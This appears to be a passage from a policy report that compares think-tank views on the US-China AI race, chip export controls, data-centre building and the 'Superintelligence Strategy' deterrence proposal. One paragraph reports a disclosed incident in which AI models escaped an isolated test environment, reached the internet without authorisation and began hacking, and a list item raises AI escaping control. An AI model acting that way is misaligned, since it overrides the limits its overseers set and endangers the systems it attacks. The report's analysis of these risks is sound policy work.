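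The same roundup covers a report by Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum on distillation, a way around the chip controls. Chinese developers gain unauthorised access to American models, ask them huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers. A CNAS commentary in The Free Press (2026) credits China's progress partly to distillation and partly to real ingenuity. If distillation works that well, chip controls can't protect an American lead without better security at the companies that run the models.

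None of this work depends on AGI being possible. Computing power is useful for weapons, business and today's AI models, so someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy can still support the controls.

### Is AGI the right thing to worry about?

CNAS authors disagreed about an AGI contest with China within a few months of each other. Bill Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* (April 2025) compared the AI rivalry with the nuclear arms race and the space race. He thought experts had paid too much attention to military and economic competition and too little to the moral questions on which the two countries differed. In its announcement, CNAS (2025) listed the areas of difference as norms of conflict, the power of the state, bioethics and catastrophic risks. On this view, the winner would also shape what governments everywhere felt free to do with AI, so Americans would have reason to care about the contest even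 if no one gained a decisive military lead.

The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), which CNAS republished that July, has a much cooler tone. Its author was pleased that the White House's new AI Action Plan never mentioned AGI. The author wrote that the term had no clear definition and that most talk of AGI arriving soon came from the laboratories, which gained users, data and revenue from the anxiety that talk caused. The author wanted policymakers to work out how to deploy and adopt AI sensibly instead.

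The complaint about definitions is fair, since the review commission had put two incompatible definitions of AGI into a single recommendation. The laboratories also have a commercial motive, but that doesn't show that their forecasts are wrong. Systems that fall short of AGI can still be dangerous, even if the threshold is vague.

That December CNAS republished a commentary from The Dispatch (2025) whose author found the public debate over AGI too polarised. Proposals ranged from a Manhattan Project to build AGI to military pre-emption to stop anyone from building it. The author recommended starting from humility, since no one knew whether AGI was possible or what it would do. That uncertainty is a sensible reason to avoid commitments that are hard to reverse, such as a crash programme or a threat of war, but it is much less helpful for deciding on smaller steps, such as planning for an accident.

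### Risk management as a way to stay ahead

Egan and colleagues had proposed such steps the month before. They accepted the Trump administration's aim of American leadership in AI but argued that achieving it required managing the risks. They thought a serious AI disaster could turn the public against American AI and set the industry back for decades, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had done to nuclear power.

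They also explained why companies could not be left to manage the risks alone. American private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in 2024, almost twelve times China's. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing power, and companies owned nearly all of it. Government laboratories had led the work on nuclear weapons, so officials knew what they had, but AI expertise was in a handful of companies that had little knowledge of national security and little commercial reason to protect it. The review commission wanted the government to acquire AGI, but Egan and colleagues were concerned that the government couldn't yet judge what the companies had already built.

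They wanted the government to develop the ability to see dangers coming, change policy quickly, and respond when something went wrong. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, would lead on AI risks and get enough money to do so. Congress would protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Officials would draft a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing, to use if the companies' voluntary promises failed. Agencies and companies would together practise responding to an incident.

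This is a clever way to make the case for safety to an administration that dislikes regulation, because it doesn't ask officials to give up the race. But Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor, and it still damaged the nuclear industry in other countries. A Chinese AI disaster could similarly turn Americans against AI, however carefully American companies behaved. Egan and colleagues recommended working with foreign governments, "including adversaries", on how to respond to AI incidents as they happen. They put this at the end of their list, but their own analogy is a reason to rank it higher.

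In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet without authorisation and begun hacking. Egan and Ruby Scanlon cited this in *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* as the first publicly known incident of its kind. The government needed a plan for the next escape whether or not those models counted as AGI. The Center Square commentary was right that the label matters little here, but the incident is also evidence against treating fears about powerful AI mainly as marketing.

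### Chinese models that are dangerous without being ahead

Remler, who had led AI policy in the State Department's office for emerging technology, examined the capabilities, design and security flaws of China's most advanced models in *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026). According to CNAS, he argued that policymakers could respond well only if they stopped thinking in relative terms, as in an "AI race," and measured absolute risks instead.

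If a Chinese company releases a model that anyone can download and that can help criminals break into hospital computers, the hospitals are in the same danger whether the best American model is a month or two years ahead. A government that looks only at that lead could see it grow and conclude that the country is safer, even though each new release has made criminals more capable.

Remler disputes the race argument's measure of success, but he still considers Chinese models a serious and growing threat. A recent CNAS commentary calls for testing and restricting them and for going "on offense against China's AI developers." Remler's approach also applies to American models, which can escape or help criminals too. But some questions still require a relative measure. An air force's prospects in a war depend on how good its opponent is, and Egan and Nie explicitly argue for equipment controls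 as a way to maintain and extend a lead.

### How would AGI become power?

Stokes's report, *Superpowers and AGI*, is the most thorough treatment of the subject that CNAS has published. He asked how AGI would change the contest between the two countries if it were imminent or already existed, but did not forecast when or whether it would arrive. He considered four interpretations of China's approach and concluded that it was a messy mix of all four. He found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was not yet the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley.

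He mainly argued that a country with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence. The AGI would have to do specific, valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. He wrote that this conversion might sometimes prove unworkable. An AGI that designs an excellent missile adds nothing to a country's forces until factories have built the missile and crews have learned to use it. Even then, the AGI has added nothing if ordinary engineers could have produced a similar design for less money.

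Stokes named five mechanisms by which AGI could shift power between the United States and China, and looked for limits to each:

1. Economic growth and productive capacity could rise. This is the mechanism in Sytsma's simulations at RAND.
2. One country could gain more influence over the information that people around the world see. If billions of people put their questions to one country's models, its government might be able to affect the answers, though users who noticed could switch to another model.
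3. AGI could provide new military capabilities. An earlier CNAS report on China's armed forces, covered by the South China Morning Post, expected most changes from AI to be incremental and narrow at first, with some revolutionary ones possible later.
4. AI systems could pursue the wrong aims on a large scale or escape control. A country could lose power this way because it had built AGI, and it might take its rival down with it.
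5. AGI could have political effects further downstream. A country that grew richer but put millions out of work might become too divided to use its new strength abroad.

Stokes's list resembles the five problems that Jim Mitre of RAND presented to the Senate, but Mitre was listing dangers to the United States, so he included terrorists with AI-designed weapons. Stokes was tracing how the balance between two states might change, so terrorists, who threaten both, are mostly absent from his list. He allowed for losses as well as gains, which people who equate AGI with victory tend to forget.

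The shorter the lead, the more the conversion argument weakens the case for racing. Stokes cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that American models were only months ahead of China's. If it takes years to turn AGI into factories, weapons and influence, a country that is months behind can have its own AGI before the leader has gained much from being first. How well each country makes that conversion would then matter more than which one reached AGI first.

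Aschenbrenner's answer to such delays was his billion AI scientists, who could presumably also plan the factory and write the training manual. They would still need machines, materials, electricity and permission to act, and an adversary would be trying to obstruct them, so some delay would probably remain. Stokes's claim that dominance would not be automatic holds up well, but he does not claim that dominance is impossible.

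### Four phases, if anyone can tell them apart

Stokes described four phases. In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI, and each government can build up its own capacity, restrict its rival's and start talks without hurry. In the second, one country is on the cusp of AGI, and its rival has the strongest reason to interfere because it may soon be too late. In the third, only one country has AGI, and the other must decide whether to copy it, disable it or live with it. In the fourth, both have AGI and need to avoid accidents and miscalculation, much as nuclear powers do.

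Stokes recognised that AGI might arrive gradually or out of sight, which would blur the phases. Washington could think that China was on the cusp of AGI when it was in fact years away or already had it. The second phase, the most dangerous, is therefore also the hardest to identify. Stokes recommended developing a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the leading systems. That would be useful under almost any policy, and the rest of his advice for a crisis depends on it.

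### Talk to China, stop China or steal from China?

The tracking system was one of Stokes's nine recommendations. He also wanted the government to balance its bets on near-term and long-term AI and keep American technology from helping China's developers. It should set up diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, and put AGI on the agenda. It should run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China developed it first. Finally, it should counter authoritarian digital infrastructure abroad, offer other countries AI that is compatible with democracy, and cushion the effects of AGI on society.

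He knew that rivalry and coordination would conflict, and wanted policymakers to manage that tension rather than choose unmanaged competition or a kind of cooperation he considered unrealistic. Countries can negotiate with an opponent while preparing to fight it, as American and Soviet diplomats did when they agreed limits on missiles that each side kept aimed at the other. In an earlier piece that CNAS summarises, Stokes and Remler urged Trump to discuss military AI with Xi, and suggested measures to prevent accidents that would not hold back military innovation. The two leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to arrange further talks.

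Theft fits Stokes's analysis better than the other hostile recommendation does. If the United States could copy a Chinese breakthrough, coming second would be less harmful, and Washington would have less reason to race or to attack. Stokes acknowledged that American intelligence agencies had not been organised to steal technological secrets for decades, so theft would take preparation. The same reasoning applies to China, whose spies may be better prepared.

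Stopping China by force is much harder to reconcile with the rest of the report. Stokes listed military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI among the options to consider, even before China had finished building it. He called this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, in a passage that the French technology site Developpez.com quotes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, adds that Stokes thought sabotage by cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But if AGI does not bring dominance by itself, the United States would be risking war with a nuclear power to prevent an advantage that China might never use. An attack would make sense only if officials were confident that China would quickly turn AGI into a lasting advantage, and they would have to decide during the phase when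 they knew least.

Stokes had recommended an exercise rather than actual strikes, and an exercise could well persuade officials that strikes would fail or do more harm than good. Much of the press coverage missed this distinction. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reported that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres. It quoted William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, who called it extremely reckless to strike them over how China might use them in future. Guancha acknowledged that a think tank report was not government policy but said that discussing such attacks in public poisoned the atmosphere. It left out Stokes's call for diplomatic channels.

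His recommendations also conflict in practice. To verify an agreement on AGI, each government would need to know where the other's largest data centres were and what they were doing. An air force would want the same information to choose targets. Beijing has less reason to share it with a government known to be rehearsing an attack, and more reason to hide its data centres.

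## What did the Institute for Progress want the government to build and to withhold?

Jacob Stokes of CNAS wanted officials to rehearse ways of stopping a Chinese AGI. Researchers at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a younger Washington think tank, worked on more practical questions. They wanted the government to help American companies build data centres faster and to restrict chip sales to China. They seldom mentioned AGI, and most of their case did not depend on it.

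Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded the Institute for Progress (IFP) in 2021. Their launch announcement, *Progress is a policy choice* (2022), described its mission as speeding up scientific, technological and industrial progress "while safeguarding humanity's future." Its staff also work on how the government funds science and on visas for skilled immigrants. IFP takes no money from companies or foreign governments, and its donors include Open Philanthropy. Watney was co-chief executive until 2026 and now runs public policy at Coefficient Giving and sits on IFP's board, according to his IFP staff profile, *Caleb Watney*.

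### The power problem

The Institute for Progress (IFP) began a series on data centres with *Compute in America* (2024), published in the same month as Aschenbrenner's essay. Its three goals were to build the computing infrastructure in the United States, power it with new energy technologies, and develop better security to protect the AI inside. Later that year, IFP researchers Tim Fist and Arnab Datta identified power as the main technical barrier specific to America, since builders everywhere faced the same chip shortages.

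In early 2025 Fist and Datta published the Institute for Progress's plan to remove that barrier. OpenAI had reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 chips drawing about 30 megawatts. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a single machine for 2028 that would draw up to 5 gigawatts, the output of several nuclear plants.

Electricity made up so little of a data centre's cost that its price was not the difficulty. Fist and Datta put the capital cost at about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, while electricity cost about $550 per chip a year. A company therefore loses far more by leaving its chips idle than by paying too much for power. This helps explain why AI companies were looking at the Gulf states, which offered both energy and money.

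Getting power quickly was much harder. A new transmission line took ten years on average, and Americans were building about 500 miles a year, down from 4,000 in 2013. A company could avoid the grid by building a gas plant beside its data centre in as little as three years, but the largest turbine maker had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. The evidence for this included a social media post and interviews with two industry experts. Geothermal power looked promising. Fist and Datta calculated that 1,500 wells could supply 5 gigawatts, and the oil industry could easily drill that many, but nobody had yet shown the technology worked on that scale.

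In a talk, also called *Compute in America*, Datta put more of the blame on the law, arguing that fear of lawsuits slows agencies and developers. Approval for one Midwestern transmission line, Cardinal-Hickory Creek, took about a decade.

### Permits in exchange for security

Fist and Datta proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions where the government would help companies build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. A White House czar would coordinate the work. Officials would look for suitable federal land and old coal sites, exempt low-impact steps from environmental review, and use the Defense Production Act to move orders for turbines and transformers to the front of the queue. The review commission's DX rating for AI relied on the same kind of priority.

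The more original part of the plan was to give companies their permits, loans and equipment sooner if they met strict security standards. A company that spends enough to keep out China's best state hackers may fall behind competitors that don't, so all of them spend too little. Fist and Datta called this a market failure, and they wanted to correct it by making good security help a company compete.

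The standards included the Pentagon's toughest certification for contractors and the federal rules for cloud services that hold sensitive data. Fist and Datta acknowledged that these standards would not stop the most sophisticated attackers. They also wanted intelligence agencies to help screen staff, track shipments of hardware and test data centres by trying to break in.

The review commission had attached no such conditions to its AGI programme. But the bargain only works on companies that need federal help. According to the Carnegie Endowment, America's biggest technology companies were due to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, so a lot of building is going ahead anyway. Carnegie also found that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition were increasingly constraining companies, which would make the government's help more valuable. The AI Now Institute,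 a critic of the industry, opposes such help and wants Washington to refuse any bailout.

The legal part of the plan is its weakest. Fist and Datta argued that lending under the Defense Production Act might let agencies waive environmental review and override state and local zoning, though they admitted that this would break with current practice. They also suggested classifying some reviews, which would make it harder for opponents to sue. That would save time, but people living beside a very large gas plant would lose much of their ability to object to it.

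### What the White House took up

IFP sent the White House 14 pages of advice, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, in March 2025, when officials were preparing the plan. The submission repeated the proposal for compute zones and added requests on open models, research, government testing, immigration and export controls. The research projects included an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project to understand how AI models work inside, and a pilot data centre able to withstand routine attacks by the most capable states, a level of security that no AI training data centre had reached.

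The plan that the White House published in July matched several of these requests. Officials promised faster environmental reviews, federal land for data centres, a research programme on the inner workings of AI models, tests of American and foreign models for national-security risks, and location checks on advanced chips. They left out IFP's proposals for attracting foreign researchers. They also did not adopt the central bargain, which would have made faster permits conditional on strong defences against hackers, although they called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use and for keeping adversaries' technology out of American infrastructure.

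The matches are weak evidence of IFP's influence, because thousands of people and organisations sent in advice and many asked for similar things. IFP built a tool for sorting through the submissions and introduced it in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025).

### How much would chip sales cost the American lead?

IFP's advice on chips in March was fairly moderate. It wanted to restrict the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but conceded that blanket bans hurt American companies and encourage foreign competitors. It suggested exempting chips from some new restrictions if they could report their location. It also pointed out a loophole that let a company in most countries buy 1,700 advanced chips without a licence, so smugglers with 60 shell companies could have bought about 100,000.

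By October the Trump administration was reportedly considering sales of a much better chip, the B30A. It had half the performance of Nvidia's best chip, the B300, at about half the price. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), IFP argued that halving a chip's performance achieves little if the customer can link twice as many chips. A Chinese company would pay only about 20 percent more than an American one for an equally powerful training cluster.

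IFP then estimated how sales to China would affect the American lead. It used processing power to express all chip production in B300 equivalents. It forecast that American companies would produce 6.89 million in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000, basing the American figure on Nvidia's revenue, chip prices and share of packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. If American customers got three-quarters of the American chips, or 5.17 million, they would have 31 times as much new computing power as China. IFP repeated the calculation for different levels of sales and smuggling.

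| Chips reaching China in 2026 | American lead if factories make extra chips for China | American lead if China's chips come from other customers' supply |
|---|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 31 times | 31 times |
| No sales, but smugglers get 4% of American chips | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| Nvidia sells China 26% of its planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| Nvidia sells China 45% of its planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
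| All American chip companies sell heavily to China | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

IFP's summary compares the 31 in the first row with the 4 in the third, which makes sales look worse than they probably would be. The 31 holds only if nobody smuggles chips. IFP based its 4 percent on a CNAS estimate of smuggling in 2024, and that amount alone would cut the lead to less than 12. The fall from 12 to 4 is a fairer measure of what legal sales would do, and it is still large.

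The ratios also cover only chips made in 2026. IFP put the existing American lead in AI supercomputers at about five to one, and a single year's sales would change that lead more slowly. The lower rows depend on how much China would buy. The 26 percent figure was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, and the 45 percent figure was based on Chinese stockpiling of chip-making equipment in 2024.

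Trump decided against selling Blackwell chips to China, then considered selling the H200, the best of Nvidia's previous generation. Nvidia advertised its newer chips as thirty times better than the H200 at running AI models, which would have made the older chip seem harmless. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), IFP argued that this figure was inflated. A factor of 2 came from a less precise number format that few companies were yet using fully, 3.5 from comparing well-networked new chips with poorly networked old ones, and 2.5 from ignoring the H200's lower price. Dividing 30 by all three makes the newer chips only 1.7 times better. IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 sales would cut the US lead over China in new computing power from between 21 and 49 times to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Shortly after IFP published the analysis, news broke that the Commerce Department would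 allow the sales.

Supporters of sales argue that withholding chips helps Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei by leaving the market to them, as Brookings did in *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025). IFP replied that Huawei could not make enough chips to fill the gap. It expected Huawei's output to be only 1 to 2 percent of American production in 2026, and thought Beijing would protect Huawei's market whatever Washington did. American chips would therefore add to China's supply instead of replacing Chinese ones. This argument is convincing for the next year or two. After that, it depends on keeping chip-making equipment and advanced memory from China, which is why IFP wanted tighter controls on both. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American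 leadership.

The Commerce Department's rule of January 2026 allowed H200 sales case by case. CNAS (2026) reported that exports of each chip were capped at half its American sales, and calculated that China could get almost 900,000 H200-equivalents. IFP estimated up to one million in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). By the measure IFP used in October, a million H200s equal about 264,000 B300s. That many would cut the lead from 31 to about 12, roughly what IFP had expected from smuggling alone.

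IFP's March paper examined whether making H200s for China would take chips away from American customers, a concern the review commission addressed in November. But China may not want all the chips it is allowed to buy. BISI, a British research group, reports in *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* that Beijing told customs officials to block H200s and warned technology companies not to buy them, even as ByteDance and others prepared large orders.

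### The Launch Sequence

In August 2025 IFP published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals for AI projects in science and security. It started from the premise that the market might not deliver the benefits of AI quickly enough, and that companies had too little reason to deal with some of the risks. The compute zones were meant to correct one such market failure by changing what companies found profitable, while *The Launch Sequence* proposed work that someone other than the companies could pay for or carry out.

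The contributors included Miles Brundage, who warned in RAND's collection that speed itself was dangerous. A forum post by alejoacelas (2025), *16 Concrete, Ambitious AI Project Proposals for Science and Security*, lists the essays. Simon Grimm proposed collecting the genetic data that AI would need to detect new disease outbreaks reliably. Another project would map the connections in a mammal's brain, partly in the hope of learning how to make AI more robust. Grimm's project would be useful against natural epidemics even if AI progress stopped. The brain map is much less likely to succeed, and it may not produce results before the AI systems it is supposed to help with are built.

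The Institute for Progress asked for more proposals in January 2026, offering $10,000 for each one it published. It sought projects to speed up science, strengthen security or adapt institutions before advanced AI became widespread.

### Does the case depend on AGI?

IFP argued for building mainly on the grounds that more computing power makes better AI. *Compute in America* noted that the computing used to train the most capable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. The country that hosts this work can earn money from it, supervise it and protect it from theft. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which used IFP's estimate of Chinese demand, expected the advantage to grow as income from AI pays for more chips, which is one of the loops in Sytsma's simulations. This is ordinary economic competition, even if it could produce a lasting lead.

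Still, IFP expected AI to become more than a profitable industry. The foreword to *The Launch Sequence* describes AI as "compounding toward something transformative" and suggests it could reshape national power within a decade. In the H200 analysis, IFP wrote that computing power might become the key to a larger lead if AI speeds up AI research. Neither passage forecasts AGI by a particular year, but a plan for tens or hundreds of gigawatts makes sense only if companies keep gaining from building much larger clusters.

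The case for withholding chips depends more on timing. In *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, Brookings cites an argument by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman that many decisions about chip exports depend on whether superintelligence is near. If it is, a temporary shortage of chips could put China at a serious disadvantage. If progress levels off, China has time to build its own chips, and lost sales matter more. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, treats self-improving AI as central to the current debate over controls. IFP's ratios compare how many chips each side would have, but they don't measure how much a lead is worth.

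### Would building and withholding feed a race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objection to racing applies to both policies. If the United States builds faster, China has more reason to hurry. If it also withholds chips, China has more reason to make its own and to believe that Washington wants to keep it permanently behind.

IFP's answer is mostly implicit. *Preparing for Launch*, the introduction to *The Launch Sequence*, argues that people should not neglect the costs of stalled progress and that governments can steer a technology as it develops. Slower AI could delay medical discoveries, for example, and better defences could make rapid progress less dangerous. These are good reasons to fund the projects, but they don't explain how Beijing would respond to an American building programme combined with a chip embargo.

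Withholding chips could make it easier for the United States to slow down, because it would preserve a lead that Parrack thought was probably large enough to allow it. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American lead in computing power. But IFP asked companies to build securely in exchange for faster permits, not to take more time for safety before training the next model.

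## What did the 2025 proposal to deter rival superintelligence projects say?

The Institute for Progress wanted to build faster at home and sell fewer chips to China, and said little about how Beijing would respond. That question had been central to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by three authors with good connections in Washington (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper argued that a government would sabotage a rival that was about to build superintelligence, so the United States should not rush to build it. It proposed that Washington deter others from trying, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and go on competing with China in most other ways.

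### The three authors

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, and advised Elon Musk's company xAI. He discussed the paper on Lawfare's podcast two weeks after it came out, in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He put the chance of things ending extremely badly at about even, down from 80 percent some years earlier.

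Hendrycks had spent years on the dangers of superintelligence, and national-security officials already knew his co-authors, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Schmidt had led the national AI commission and now chaired its successor, SCSP. Wang was the founder and chief executive of Scale AI, which supplied data to AI companies and the Pentagon. Michael Kratsios, a former managing director at Scale, became Trump's science adviser, as Hendrix (2025) recounts in *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*. The government's AI Safety Institute had also recently made Scale a partner in testing models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*.

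### Why a rival would attack

The reasoning behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts with a project that is close to success. Hendrycks gave the example of OpenAI, which he thought had about 200 researchers. An AI that did AI research well might give it the equivalent of 100,000 world-class researchers, each working a hundred times as fast as a human. The paper calls this feedback loop an "intelligence recursion", which could end in an intelligence explosion.

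A rival government would then have two outcomes to fear. The developers might lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, or they might keep control, and their government could use the system against its rivals. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (Hendrycks, 2025), a commentary for AI safety researchers on the paper, Hendrycks wrote that a controlled superintelligence might give its owner a "strategic monopoly on power". He admitted that this would probably require a way around nuclear deterrence, which would be difficult to find. Like Aschenbrenner, he gave the example of sensors that could find submarines, and he added missile defences that could stop retaliation.

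The rival doesn't need to know which outcome is more likely, because it is worse off in both. By this argument, Americans should expect Beijing to try to stop an American superintelligence whether they think runaway AI is far-fetched or fear it above everything else. This holds only if Beijing believes that superintelligence is possible and that the Americans are getting close.

### From spying to air strikes

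A government has to find a rival project before it can stop it, so the first step is espionage. Hendrycks thought China had little more to do here, and called the United States "basically an open book". He said that hackers could read an AI company's internal messages through an unknown flaw in the workplace messaging service Slack, and that more than a tenth of the top researchers at the leading American companies were Chinese nationals. He did not accuse these researchers of spying, but he thought the Chinese government could pressure them through their families.

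The next step is covert sabotage, such as spoiling the training of a model. Open cyberattacks on a data centre or the power plant that supplies it come after that. If these fail, some leaders might consider bombing the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary, but they allow that in dire circumstances a state might threaten things unrelated to AI or start a wider conflict. They call attacks on a rival's AI projects "maiming attacks".

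An example with made-up numbers shows why a government would try a cyberattack before an air strike. Suppose it expects a loss of 100 if the rival project succeeds. A cyberattack with a 20 percent chance of stopping the project reduces that expected loss by 20, so it is worthwhile if the expected loss from retaliation is less than 20. An air strike with an 80 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if the expected loss from the war that might follow is less than 80. Against a nuclear power, that loss could easily be higher. Threats of cyberattack are therefore easier to believe than threats of bombing. If the government behind the project believes them, it has little reason to spend a fortune on a system that its rivals will sabotage.

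### Does the standoff already exist?

"Superintelligence Strategy" makes this claim more strongly in some places than in others. The abstract says that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" for the AI superpowers, because a destabilising project would be fairly easy to sabotage. The executive summary says only that the world is already approaching a dynamic like nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks made a weaker claim still in his interview with Frazier, where he said he was describing where the world might be later. He did not think China had been aware of the idea, since the paper had only just introduced it.

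The claim is most believable in its weakest form, that both countries could probably damage each other's data centres in 2025. But a threat deters only if the other side knows about it and understands what would trigger it. By Hendrycks's own account, China had not yet started to think in these terms, so at most half of the standoff was in place.

### Keeping it stable

*Superintelligence Strategy* therefore proposed measures to make the threats clearer and less likely to start a war. It said governments should tell each other which actions would bring which responses, and should build data centres far from cities. During the Cold War, planners began to favour aiming nuclear weapons at military bases rather than cities, and Hendrycks wanted something similar for AI. If a data centre shares a power plant with a city, an attack on the plant also cuts power to homes and hospitals, and the victim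 is much more likely to escalate.

Governments would also need to see into each other's data centres. Hendrycks suggested that an AI inspector could examine a rival's code and report only whether the project complied with the agreed rules, so the rival could prove its compliance without revealing how its models worked. This would partly address Vaynman and Volpe's objection that inspectors would see too many secrets. But it depends on technology that Hendrycks thought researchers still had to develop, and each side would have to trust the inspecting AI.

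Hendrycks was also less worried about Chinese spying on American AI companies than Aschenbrenner, Gladstone AI and the Institute for Progress, who had all treated it as a dangerous weakness. He thought that securing the companies against a superpower would take years, cause them to lose many of their best researchers and make the standoff less stable, since each side would know less about the other. He pointed to the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to inspect each other's territory from the air. He wanted the companies to concentrate on keeping out terrorists and disloyal employees. But a spy who can confirm that no superintelligence project is under way can often copy useful research too, so this openness would help China catch up.

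*Superintelligence Strategy* leaves open the possibility of building superintelligence later. It says that if humanity chooses to attempt an intelligence recursion, it should do so under controlled conditions, with extensive preparation and oversight and without intense competitive pressure. Hendrycks thought other states might accept such a project if it were multilateral or if its sponsors clearly shared the benefits. Until then, the rivalry would continue in robotics, chips and drones. He expected AI companies to keep competing as fast as they could because investors and rivals left them little choice, and he told people who wanted more safety to pressure governments rather than companies.

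### The case against an American Manhattan Project

If this account of how rivals would behave is right, the review commission's plan to race to AGI would fail. Hendrycks gave several reasons:

- **Other countries would notice.** Satellites would pick up a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers suddenly disappeared from public life.
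- **The project would be easy to attack.** Its data centres would be large, fixed targets. Protecting one against physical attack would be very expensive.
- **Secrecy would slow the work down.** Many researchers have family or roots in rival countries, and many others would not get a security clearance.
- **The American lead was too small.** Hendrycks thought competition with China had become much closer over the previous year, so the United States could no longer count on pulling far enough ahead to finish before anyone reacted.

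*Superintelligence Strategy* also argued that the project would provoke the attacks it could not withstand. It said the project's supporters assumed "rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide", meaning that other countries would do nothing to avoid being dominated or killed. Katzke and Futerman had made a similar argument.

Most of these reasons apply to private projects too. Satellites can see a company's data centre as easily as an army's, and Beijing would have as much to fear from a superintelligence owned by OpenAI if it thought Washington could use it. Keeping the government out of AGI development would therefore not be enough. The deciding factor is whether a rival can see that an American project, public or private, is making a bid for superintelligence. The proposal leaves room for a great deal of rapid AI development that stops short of such a bid, but it is difficult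 to agree on where that line is.

### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence doesn't work well on terrorists, who may have nothing to lose and no data centre to threaten. The second part of the strategy is therefore to keep the means of building dangerous AI away from them, much as governments try to control nuclear material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. The authors proposed three kinds of security:

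1. *Compute security* means knowing where advanced AI chips are. Governments would track shipments, keep inventories and use chips that can report their location.
2. *Information security* means stopping the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.
3. *AI security* means safeguards in the models and services themselves. Companies that make DNA to order already screen for known pathogens, and AI companies could similarly detect and refuse requests for help with a bioweapon.

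These chip measures differ from the ones the Institute for Progress wanted. Hendrycks thought controls that denied chips to powerful states were worth considering, but the paper focuses on keeping chips from terrorists and rogue states. He argued that China could support this because it shares that interest with the United States, just as Washington wants Moscow to know where its own nuclear material is.

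The third part of the proposal, on competitiveness, would be the most familiar to China hawks. *Superintelligence Strategy* called for the armed forces to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to bring AI carefully into command and control. It also called for more American factories for AI chips, because the supply depends on Taiwan. Hendrycks said many forecasters put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan this decade at 20 percent or more. He said an invasion would wipe out America's main advantage and called it a "clear loss condition that we're sleepwalking into". Governments would also need laws for AI agents and ways to limit the political disruption from rapid automation.

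### Which parts of the race argument survive?

The authors accepted the race argument's first claim, that AGI may come within years, but relied little on it, since deterrence would follow the same logic if superintelligence were twenty years away. Hendrycks thought AGI could arrive in the next few years, but he found the term slippery and preferred to ask when AI would gain particular abilities, such as expert skill in virology.

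The proposal relied heavily on the claim that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a lasting advantage. If the advantage were brief, China would have much less reason to risk a war over it, and an American crash programme would be less dangerous.

*Superintelligence Strategy* did not depend on the third claim, that China's government is trying to be first. Its argument required only that China would refuse to let the United States win. It accepted part of the fourth claim, rejecting an American race to superintelligence but keeping the advice to move fast on chips, weapons and adoption. It also gave the United States a way to hold China back, the threat of sabotage, though in its account China could make the same threat.

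### The "AI war" and the moonshots

Six weeks earlier, Wang had sounded much more like a supporter of racing. In January 2025 he bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that said "America must win the AI war", Axios reported in *Global AI fight* (2025). Scale AI's *Win the AI War*, the letter to Trump behind the advertisement, warned that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 and no longer were.

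Yet the letter does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Wang asked the president to spend more on putting AI to use, prepare workers, make federal agencies' data ready for AI by 2027, produce cheaper energy, and test advanced models for unforeseen risks. These requests all fit under competitiveness, and they also suited his company. Wang wrote that leading technology companies put about 30 percent of their AI investment into data, while the government put roughly 90 percent of its own into algorithms, and he wanted Washington to divide its spending more like industry. *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (Wang, 2025), his testimony to a House committee in April, a month after the paper, describes how to stay ahead of China in the "global race for leadership" in AI.

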